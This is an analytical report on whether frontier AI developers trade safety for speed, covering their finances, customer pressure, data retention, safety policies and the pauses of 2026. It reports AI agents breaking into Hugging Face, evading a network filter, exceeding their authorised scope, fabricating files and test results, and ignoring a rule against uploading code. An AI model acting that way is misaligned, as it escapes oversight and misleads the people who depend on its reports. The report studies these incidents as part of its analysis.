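| Google | Not met | Not met | Audited group accounts, with no separate figures for frontier AI |
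| Meta | Not met | Not met | The same |
| Anthropic | Not met | Partly met | Published accounts, but unaudited for 2026 |
| xAI | Not met | Partly met | Depends on how much SpaceX is willing to spend |
| OpenAI | Partly met | Met | Press reports and no published accounts |

Smaller Chinese developers such as Zhipu would probably be graded "met" in both columns, while Alibaba would not be graded "met" in either. These developers don't change the industry's grade, because their models are all more than three months behind the best American ones.

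The grade for short delays is fairly secure, since four of the five American developers could lose months of sales without much trouble. It should rise to "partly met" if OpenAI fails to raise money on acceptable terms, or if a lender makes a loan conditional on a release date. The grade for long slowdowns should fall to "not met" if Anthropic's revenue passes about $140 billion a year and OpenAI publishes audited accounts showing that it no longer spends more cash than it takes in. It should rise to "met" if Anthropic's revenue stops growing before 2028, when much larger payments to its suppliers fall due.

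## Whether customers, staff and investors reward safety

Most frontier developers can afford a delay of a few months, but they still need a reason to spend money on safety. If customers, staff or investors favour careful developers, competition could raise safety instead of lowering it.

### Two arguments that competition helps

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, accepts that pressure to release better models could tempt companies to skimp on testing, but argues that it has also given them a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. It puts a model through realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse, and a second model scores the result. Engineers can then work on raising that score, as they would with a coding benchmark. Jan Leike,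 who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called Petri the company's first alignment measure "to hill-climb on".

By this measure, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became much better behaved during 2025, even as they grew more capable. Rinehart doesn't explain why a company would want a better score, but presumably it's because a model that lies or ignores instructions is also a worse product.

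Rinehart says xAI was "a different story altogether". It faced the same competition as the others, so competition alone can't be enough. Less frequent misbehaviour also doesn't necessarily mean less harm. If a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does four times as much damage, the expected harm doubles. Rinehart says the trend may not last as models improve, and he was writing in April, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

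Amodei describes a different mechanism, the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a few candidates choose Anthropic over its rivals because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect, and rivals can also adopt the safety research Anthropic publishes. He still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and offers the Race to the Top as a way to counteract it.

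How far a practice spreads through hiring should depend on what it costs. Suppose that losing a researcher to a rival costs a company $2 million. A practice that costs $20 million is worth copying if the company would otherwise lose more than ten researchers. The seven-week delay in the earlier example, which costs $1.9 billion in sales, is worth copying only if the company would otherwise lose more than 950. Hiring can therefore spread cheap practices much more easily than expensive ones. OpenAI's response to Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this pattern, since OpenAI promised to match them and then gave its own evaluators much narrower access.

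The only evidence for "almost without fail" is Amodei's word, and his company benefits from the claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. His bigger objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence at the same time. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's standards are too low, spreading them is not worth speeding up the race.

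A reputation for safety can also make a company faster. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* credits Anthropic's safety justifications with giving the company "its magic". According to a passage apparently from the same essay, quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, these justifications work because Anthropic sincerely believes them, while OpenAI lost its lead partly because it was "at war with itself". Staff who believe in the mission probably work harder, but some of that work goes into making models more capable. Zarkesh made a similar point about his former colleagues, and his departure shows that staff can also withdraw their support.

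### Safety that buyers notice

Customers have a direct interest in some kinds of safety and very little in others.

| Kind of safety | Who suffers without it | When the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and following instructions | The buyer | Often within days |
| Privacy | The buyer and its clients | When lawyers read the contract, or after a leak |
| Security | The buyer and its clients | Usually after a break-in |
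| Preventing biological misuse | Mostly strangers | When a filter refuses a harmless request |
| Preventing loss of control | Potentially everyone | Rarely, except when an agent disobeys in a small way |

Buyers punish unreliable models quickly. The critic behind Tech Trenches, who pays for Claude, says that Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks and that he went back to Opus 4.5. Users nicknamed Opus 4.7 "Gaslightus" because it invented files and defended test results that didn't exist. These accounts come from unhappy users, but they fit Mowshowitz's explanation for Anthropic's slower third quarter.

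Customers' demand for obedient models may also help with more serious dangers. One of the critic's coding agents twice uploaded code to a shared server, despite a rule in capital letters against doing so. A developer that fixes this to please customers may learn something about keeping more powerful agents under control. However, the main break-ins of 2026 happened during the developers' own tests, when no customer was using the product.

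Protection against misuse can make a product more annoying. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is for help with a biological weapon, and that a filter blocks 90 per cent of those requests and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The filter would refuse about 1,100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stopped. Any filter for a very rare danger has this problem. Ordinary users notice only the refusals, so a rival with a looser filter seems to have the better product.

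Buyers also care a lot about price and capability. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' growing resistance to the cost of AI, including one company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Yet in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card company. Payment data don't show why companies chose Anthropic. Anthropic itself says its success depends largely on having the most advanced and capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

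Buyers' reactions when a safeguard for other people causes them trouble are better evidence of whether they value safety than their stated views. If asked, most would say they value it, and many would mean privacy or reliability.

### The fight over data retention

In June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts promised it would keep nothing. It wanted to catch attacks that show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Anthropic said it would not train its models on the data.

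The rule reduced customers' privacy but mainly protected other people from cyberattacks. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September article in the newsletter The Batch. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, refused to test the model because it did not want to expose its private questions. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*, a less established source, reports that the day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told employees not to use it for work, even though Microsoft resells the model.

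Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its data retention requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". That month, OpenAI promised eligible business customers that it would keep none of their data from its most capable models. Anthropic had dropped the requirement by early September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to customers who could not use the models with sensitive information.

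One day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was developing a replacement. That work must have started before the announcement, so the announcement alone doesn't explain Anthropic's retreat. Customers' complaints, and perhaps the expectation that a rival would exploit them, were already having an effect.

Anthropic released an early version of the replacement on November 23. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but on their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic receives an alert but cannot see the conversations.

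This should work fairly well if a criminal has stolen a customer's account, because the customer will want to know, but it works much less well if the customer is the attacker. Also, for nearly three months, eligible customers could use the models without Anthropic keeping any data.

This episode supports both sides. Competition pushed two companies to look for ways to detect misuse without reading their customers' data (OpenAI is working on a similar system), which is the kind of invention Rinehart expects. But it also weakened a safeguard that Anthropic had thought worth having to protect third parties.

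Whether this was strictly a race to the bottom depends on what OpenAI wanted. Anthropic's warning about competitors suggests it would have kept the rule if everyone else had adopted it. There is no sign that OpenAI would have agreed, and it may have thought privacy was more important. Customers had good reasons to think so too. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, but OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

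### The Pentagon as a customer

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's limits would protect people under surveillance and people in war zones, none of whom are its customers.

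In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

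The $200 million contract is now a minor loss, since Anthropic takes in that much in slightly more than a day at its third-quarter pace. Losing contractors could cost more, because a company that must keep Claude out of its Pentagon work may find it easier to stop using Claude entirely. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and it overtook OpenAI in business customers two months after the designation. Some buyers may have admired its stand. The dispute shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse one powerful customer while demand from other customers was growing fast, but a developer with weaker sales might have given in.

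### What caution costs, according to the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Several other risk factors describe how being careful or clashing with the government could hurt the business.

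| Cost | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| Slower progress | Safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue |
| Unhappy customers | Data retention has caused trouble for Fable |
| Lost government business | The Pentagon dispute could cause "material revenue losses" |
| Damage to its reputation | Government action could put off customers, partners, staff and investors |

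Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes another example from the prospectus. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. This disruption resulted at least as much from having powerful models as from being cautious.

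The prospectus shows what Anthropic's lawyers thought could happen, but it doesn't estimate how much caution has cost. Anthropic also warns about the risks of carelessness, saying that a serious incident at *any* frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

Investors knew all this and still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 Anthropic had expected. Axios had reported in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might make some investors value the stock less. The high price suggests that any such discount was small compared with the appeal of Anthropic's growth, but it does not show that investors paid extra for safety. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace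 safety".

### Why the share price proves little

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports that the shares rose 7.6 per cent that day, from $91.88 to $98.85. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but the rise alone doesn't show that they were.

But Anthropic joined the MSCI Global Standard indexes at the close of trading on the same day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, and other investors often buy earlier, hoping to sell to them. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise, since SpaceX fell by nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100. The inclusion may explain some or all of Anthropic's rise.

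The delay was also partly known already, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. Investors who read the filing had priced that in before the shares began trading.

The shares also moved this much on other days. They rose about 11 per cent on November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, judging by the earlier price in *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (2026). They rose 8.3 per cent on December 3, when MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* listed no safety announcement among the day's news. Nobody can pick out an effect of 2 or 3 per cent in either direction when a stock regularly moves by 8 per cent or more in a day.

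The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. Counting all the shares that could exist, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, so the rise on November 30 added roughly $125 billion. A six-week delay seems unlikely to have been worth close to that much to shareholders.

Tech Trenches concludes, more modestly, that investors did not see the delay as a cost. Even this is uncertain, because share purchases ahead of the index change could have hidden a fall of several per cent. Given the share price, though, investors were probably not horrified. A better test would be an unexpected delay, on a day with no other major news, at a company with years of share prices for comparison.

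### How far this offsets the other conditions

The market supports reliability, obedience and privacy fairly well. A company that neglects them loses customers, as in the first section's stag hunt, so there is little reason to expect a race to the bottom on them. The market probably supports security too, though buyers may learn that a company's security is weak only after a break-in.

Preventing biological misuse and loss of control gets much less support. Customers may support some of this work unintentionally, when the same fix also improves the product. The rest depends mostly on staff, who understand the dangers better than customers do and are hard to replace. Staff can probably get companies to take cheap precautions, such as letting in outside evaluators, but the threat of losing recruits isn't enough to make companies accept a long delay, because it costs too much.

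The grades for external harm and unverifiable safety should therefore stay at "met", because both rest mainly on dangers to people who aren't customers. Rewards for safety from customers, staff and investors offset these two conditions only slightly. The offset would be larger if a developer kept an unpopular safeguard for third parties for a year without losing business to a laxer rival, or if big customers began to demand such safeguards in their contracts. Two customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so demands from only a few buyers would make a difference.

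## What companies did when safety and speed conflicted

The conditions graded so far put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety, but a company can resist that pressure. If frontier developers are in a race to the bottom, we would expect them to weaken their safety promises as rivals advance, spend less time on tests, and delay releases only when rivals do too.

Restraint is evidence against a race to the bottom only if a company in one would have been unlikely to show it. Even a reckless company might stop for two weeks after an accident, because it has to find the fault before it can continue. Restraint is much stronger evidence if it requires a large sacrifice, comes before anything has gone wrong, doesn't depend on rivals doing the same, and lasts.

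### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the replacement, in which Anthropic promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long campaigned for AI regulation, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He thinks Anthropic is the most striking case because it talked so much about safety.

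The new wording closely matches what we would expect in a race to the bottom, because Anthropic's caution now depends on how close its rivals are. A lead at the frontier typically lasts about seven weeks, and Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant, so it will often be free to carry on.

But Anthropic's old pledge already allowed exceptions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, traces their history. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.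 The 2026 version is looser still, because the exception now applies even if the rival is as careful as Anthropic, provided it is close behind.

The timing fits the prediction less well. By Amodei's later account, Anthropic was several months ahead of its rivals when it loosened its promise, and first had models of its new Mythos class that same month. It may have expected to lose the lead soon, but it then kept the model from the public for about four months. The rewritten policy is better evidence of what Anthropic feared than of what it did later.

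### Clauses that follow a rival down

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks measured their models' risks partly against competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This comparison is based on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company may prevent little harm by refusing to give the same help.

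OpenAI and Google had no such provisions in their first frameworks and added them in 2025. OpenAI's has the most conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI says the last condition is partly meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Meta treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model, so a rival's equally dangerous model might put Meta's below the threshold.

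A company that relies on one of these clauses has to know that its rival's model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. The first two are hard to establish from outside. In 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a danger threshold.

The third depends on whether people with bad intentions already use the laxest model. Suppose three companies receive 45, 45 and 10 of every 100 dangerous requests, and their filters block 99, 95 and 60 per cent of them. About seven get through. If the first two companies weaken their filters to block only 61 per cent, each is still stricter than the third, as OpenAI's clause requires, but 39 get through. Weakening the filters would do no damage only if everyone making these requests already used the third company's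 model, in which case 40 were getting through from the start.

Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers switch so readily. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it awkward to use, or may get more help from two models than from either one alone. The reasoning is even weaker for accidents, because more people are exposed to a fault when more companies tolerate it. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly double that of a single model.

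If two companies both promised, as OpenAI has, to keep their safeguards above a rival's level, they could not undercut each other, but a third company without such a rule could still set the level for everyone. Small reductions in safety also compound. If a company raises the risk by 10 per cent five times, judging each increase minor, the risk ends up 61 per cent higher. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

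The clauses suggest that developers are in a dilemma rather than in Deadlock. Google wrote that some precautions are of limited use to society unless the whole industry adopts them, which implies that it would prefer everyone to be careful, though a company that wanted weak safeguards anyway might write the same thing as an excuse. A clause shows only what a company has allowed itself to do. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so outsiders should at least find out if that happens.

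### How long companies test

There is very little public evidence on whether developers are cutting their testing time. The best-documented conflict between safety and speed is from February 2025, when safety staff warned Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, competitors were hurrying out their own models and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

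Amodei did what a careful executive should do when he accepted a week's delay in 2025, though he later called the decision painful. Given that difficulty, a developer with an ambiguous warning and no one like Amodei in charge might well have skipped the delay. One case cannot show a trend, however, and METR's 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026 aren't comparable because that figure covers an outside tester's access, not the company's own work.

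Even if testing time has stayed the same, it may no longer be enough. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that more capable models can have problems that take longer to find, such as flaws in how they behave in large groups or on very long tasks. The post proposes a legal minimum period of safety testing before internal deployment, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. This would remove the temptation to gain a few days on a rival by testing for less than the minimum.

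### The delays of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had delayed until August 28 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It had also paused other reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 20, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause its other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

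Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests in August and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on September 30, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic announced the broadest set of measures so far.

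| Date (2026) | What the company did | Trigger | Length | Cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept Mythos from the public | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About four months | A large part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Partners had access from April, but the February date is Anthropic's word |
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | No figure | Only OpenAI's account |
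| August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | Followed break-ins by its own models | Several weeks for the training | No figure | Only Anthropic's account |
| Late September | OpenAI paused other work on its most capable models | An agent evading a network filter | Probably under eight weeks | No figure | Only OpenAI's account |
| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | A successor was out by November 19 | Perhaps three to seven weeks with an older model on sale | Press reports of the reason |
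| September 30 | Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unclear, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 | Probably small | Customers can see the limits but not the reason |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks | Two or three days of progress, by Lifland's estimate | Anthropic's account, including its prospectus |
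| From November 30 | Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse | Until detection improves | No figure | Customers can see what is on sale |
| From November 30 | Anthropic began waiting before new models help build their successors | The danger of full recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | Up to about five weeks in total, in models | No announced check |

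Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. There is much less evidence about how Google, Meta and xAI handle such conflicts than about how Anthropic and OpenAI do.

### Was Mythos caution or a shortage of chips?

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos comes closest to restraint that is costly, early and unilateral. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially withheld entirely from the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it only to partners working on cyber defence, so that they could repair important software before attackers had the same help.

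In a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in October, Amodei said that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The amount of revenue lost is unknown. Anthropic's sales averaged about $11 billion every four months in the first half of the year, so if Mythos would have raised sales by a fifth, holding it back cost about $2.2 billion in sales over four months.

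R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power, as well as safety concerns, probably influenced Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Three days before announcing the model, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, saying it had to manage its capacity. Its website had been up only 98.73 per cent of the time over 90 days, with about 27 hours of downtime. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve extra customers, it gave up less business than it appears to have by withholding its most demanding model.

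Scarcity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A company that cared only about revenue could have sold limited access to the highest bidders, but Anthropic gave access to defenders and offered $100 million in credits. Mowshowitz admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but he thought a false claim would have been exposed quickly because Anthropic had demonstrated real flaws and some of the world's largest technology and security firms had joined the programme.

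Holding back a model does not keep its abilities from others for long. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. By October, Anthropic said that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software. Defenders therefore had about six months from the start of Project Glasswing before another developer caught up. Refusing a customer can have an even shorter effect. OpenAI announced a deal covering classified networks hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, according to Axios.

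The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June does not belong in the table because the White House imposed it. Officials objected to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need to switch the model off. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, largely takes his side. The supposed trick was to ask Fable to fix some code, and a good programming model can hardly repair code without finding its flaws. So the episode is poor evidence of either caution or recklessness at Anthropic.

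### OpenAI stopped after accidents

OpenAI paused training only after something had gone wrong, and none of the pauses seems to have lasted more than about two months. Reacting to accidents is in the company's own interest, since another break-in would bring more lawsuits and investigations.

OpenAI stopped work on its best models even though Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident. This contradicts the prediction that a developer delays only when others do. In August, two companies paused in the same month, but each was dealing with break-ins by its own agents, so the timing doesn't show that they coordinated.

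The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on a test before customers had the model. In the earlier example, losing a fifth of its sales for seven weeks would cost OpenAI about $1.1 billion, so the decision may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The delay was brief, and by November 19 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* says the new model matched Anthropic's Fable on one index of capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell from the release alone whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, which would mean the test worked as intended, or had merely accepted a slightly lower standard, which would look like a race to the bottom.

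Google's restriction on Argon is even weaker evidence that a company put safety ahead of speed. Companies often limit a new model at first because they are short of chips or want to find ordinary faults, and Google has released Gemini 4 models in quick succession, with no sign of a slowdown.

### What six weeks and 14 days achieve

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January.

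If his account is right, this was early and unilateral. It also went beyond what the February policy seems to require, since Anthropic could hardly claim a significant lead when OpenAI had just drawn level on at least one index. A company can therefore be more careful than its weakened promises require.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both claims can be true because Anthropic may release a new product six weeks later than planned, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, and the January run can use whatever they discover.

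Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of November 30, according to Tech Trenches, and closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI. The rise is only weak evidence that investors did not mind, because index funds were buying that day, as described in the previous section.

For the first 14 days after training a frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. This wait has a larger effect in models of the AI race because it recurs with every new frontier model.

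Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated what waits of this kind would do to the arrival of superintelligence (ASI). They used the AI Futures Project's model of how research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland's estimates are for two earlier milestones:

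| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The delays are so short mainly because developers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research a quarter faster than the previous one. If researchers wait 60 days for it, the work they do in that time would have taken 48 days with the new model, so they lose 12 days. They lose time again with each generation, so the total delay grows.

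These results assume that AI research accelerates towards superintelligence as the AI Futures Project expects. Lifland also assumes that the wait covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other.

Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. In Gould and Bostock's figures, as the wait lengthens from 14 to 60 days, each extra day adds slightly less than two days of delay. If that held for longer waits, a developer would have to wait about six months with each new model to gain a year.

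Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and finds a 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. Even if Anthropic stopped all its research for 14 days at each one, the total would be only 84 days. The wait is still useful as practice, as Lifland says, because a company that has built procedures for 14 days can extend them to 90.

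Outsiders would need a way to check that a developer had waited. annawang suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash (a short code calculated from the model's exact parameters) and then run only safety tests on that version for a fixed number of days. Sending the hash would establish when the wait began, which Anthropic now decides for itself. The auditor would still have to check computer logs to see whether anyone had used the model for anything else during that time.

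### Fear of regulators

A developer might slow down because it expects the government to punish it if it doesn't. OpenAI was facing investigations and lawsuits when it paused, and Anthropic had learned in June how abruptly officials can shut down a product. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to in ways that aren't obvious.

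Restraint that comes from fear of regulation is still real, and regulators are one of the main reasons older industries avoid a race to the bottom, as the first section explained. But such restraint may disappear when the threat does, and it will be weakest where officials cannot see what a company is doing. The Mythos delay is harder to explain by fear of regulation, because it began months before the June shutdown and before the year's main break-ins became public.

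### The charge of shutting out competitors

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules to benefit itself, usually at its rivals' expense. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", based on his long experience with corporate claims. This is one journalist's impression, and even if Clark and Amodei are sincere, the rules they support could also benefit Anthropic.

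Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing near product launches and financing events. The second pacing essay came out 11 days after the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that this is weak evidence that it times its warnings to those events. Tech Trenches' timeline includes Opus 5.5 on September 22, the public prospectus on October 26, Fable 5.2 on November 9 and the listing on November 19. About three-quarters of the days from September to November were within 11 days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked suspicious too.

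The proposed rules would protect the leading developers to some extent. If audits and embedded evaluators cost each developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15 per cent of its revenue on them, while a challenger with revenue of $1 billion would spend 10 per cent. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but not a company that is about to catch up. Freedom Bunker also reports Brivael Le Pogam's objection that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it.

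The waiting period does not fit the charge as well. A law that makes companies wait hurts the leader most, because the leader gains the most from using its best model to develop the next one.

A draft federal bill that leaked in October supports a different suspicion, that Anthropic wanted weak rules for itself. The company had been promoting the bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported.

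Calvin responded with a list of complaints, including that Anthropic had quietly changed its safety commitments. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same conduct by OpenAI as proof of greed. Amodei conceded in reply that the company could have handled some of the points better. Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further in most areas and that developers should remain liable for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. It matters more whether the bill Anthropic now lobbies for resembles the essay or the draft.

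Regulatory capture cannot explain most of the delays in the table, because they placed no burden on other companies. Anthropic could have asked for a law without holding back Mythos for four months, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not protect OpenAI from rivals. A company can make real sacrifices by holding back its own models and still lobby selfishly, and the evidence on Anthropic fits that combination better than either pure caution or pure self-interest.

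January should provide a better test, because Anthropic will have to decide then whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start training, possibly after a competitor has moved ahead. If a competitor has moved ahead and Anthropic still waits longer, and it lets METR confirm that the work was unfinished and that training had not begun, this will be the first independently confirmed case of a leading developer accepting a lasting competitive disadvantage for safety.
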